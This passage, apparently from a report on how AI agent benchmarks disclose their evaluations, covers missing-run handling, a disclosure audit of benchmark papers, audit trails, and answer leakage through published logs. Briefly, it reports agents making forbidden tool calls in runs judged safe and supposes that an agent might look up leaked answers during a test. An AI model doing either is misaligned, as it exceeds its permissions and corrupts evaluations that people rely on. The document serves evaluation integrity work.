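Few evaluators publish the number of runs that failed, crashed or were skipped. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported this number beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without showing how many, and others counted them as ordinary failures or mentioned them only in a log.

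The way an evaluation treats missing results can change a comparison between agents. Masters and colleagues compared two coding agents that used the same version of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, while Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 if only submitted patches are scored. A report of either figure should include the number of missing patches.

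*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores papers on how fully they describe their evaluations. Each field gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and a paper's score is the average of the fields that apply to it. The table compares eight agent benchmarks with four older benchmarks of fixed questions and short programs.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older static benchmarks |
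|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types and numbers of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average paper score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers received any credit for reporting what its runs cost. None identified its software environment by digest, a code calculated from the environment's contents that changes if the contents change. Several gave a name instead, which a developer can later attach to a different environment.

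The scaffold field, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, although they suggest that it lowers it. Without the field, the average falls from 0.38 to 0.36. Agents average lower because of the missing costs and weaker descriptions of versions and failures.

A single auditor scored each paper once, and some scores look inconsistent. The written rules give full credit for model settings if a paper names its sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The SWE-bench paper gives both but received 0.5, while the AgentBench paper received 1 for much the same information. Changing one score by 0.5 moves an agent paper's average by 0.1, so the exact averages are less certain than the complete lack of cost figures. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well current leaderboards describe their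 runs or whether the results are correct.

### Audit trails and leaked answers

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of who reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what the tests require beyond the task description, how the evaluator checked for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are better checked than others, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for the better-checked tasks.

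Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4.6-point gain would remain after an audit like those OpenAI ran on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

Publishing the logs as well lets other people find faults and ask new questions. Masters and colleagues reused the published records of a safety benchmark called GAP. They found that the agent had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 (21%) of the 4,855 runs whose written responses had been judged safe. They could calculate this without running any agent again because the records included both the text and the tool calls.

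But logs also contain the tasks and often the answers. The airline records are an extreme case, because the scorer wrote the reference solution into most of them. A company might include such records in a model's training data, and an agent with web access might find them during a test.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its logs to keep them away from web scrapers, but Kapoor and colleagues also publish the decryption program, so any researcher can read them. The encryption offers little protection against a person or a capable agent that deliberately looks for the answers.

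Evaluators can publish the verdict for each run, costs, version numbers and the share of runs scored while revealing almost nothing about the answers. Readers can use this information to recalculate averages, paired comparisons and tiers. For the full logs, Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing private details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Masters and colleagues would have evaluators state in each release what they removed and why. Controlled access works as an outside check only if the company whose agent is being ranked can't choose the reviewers or block their findings. Evaluators can make the full logs public once the benchmark is no longer in use.

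An audit's explanations can give answers away by naming a function that a hidden test requires, such as `get_annotation` in the Pylint task. While a benchmark is still in use, the auditor can publish the task's number and the type of fault, and give the details only to the people who will repair the task.
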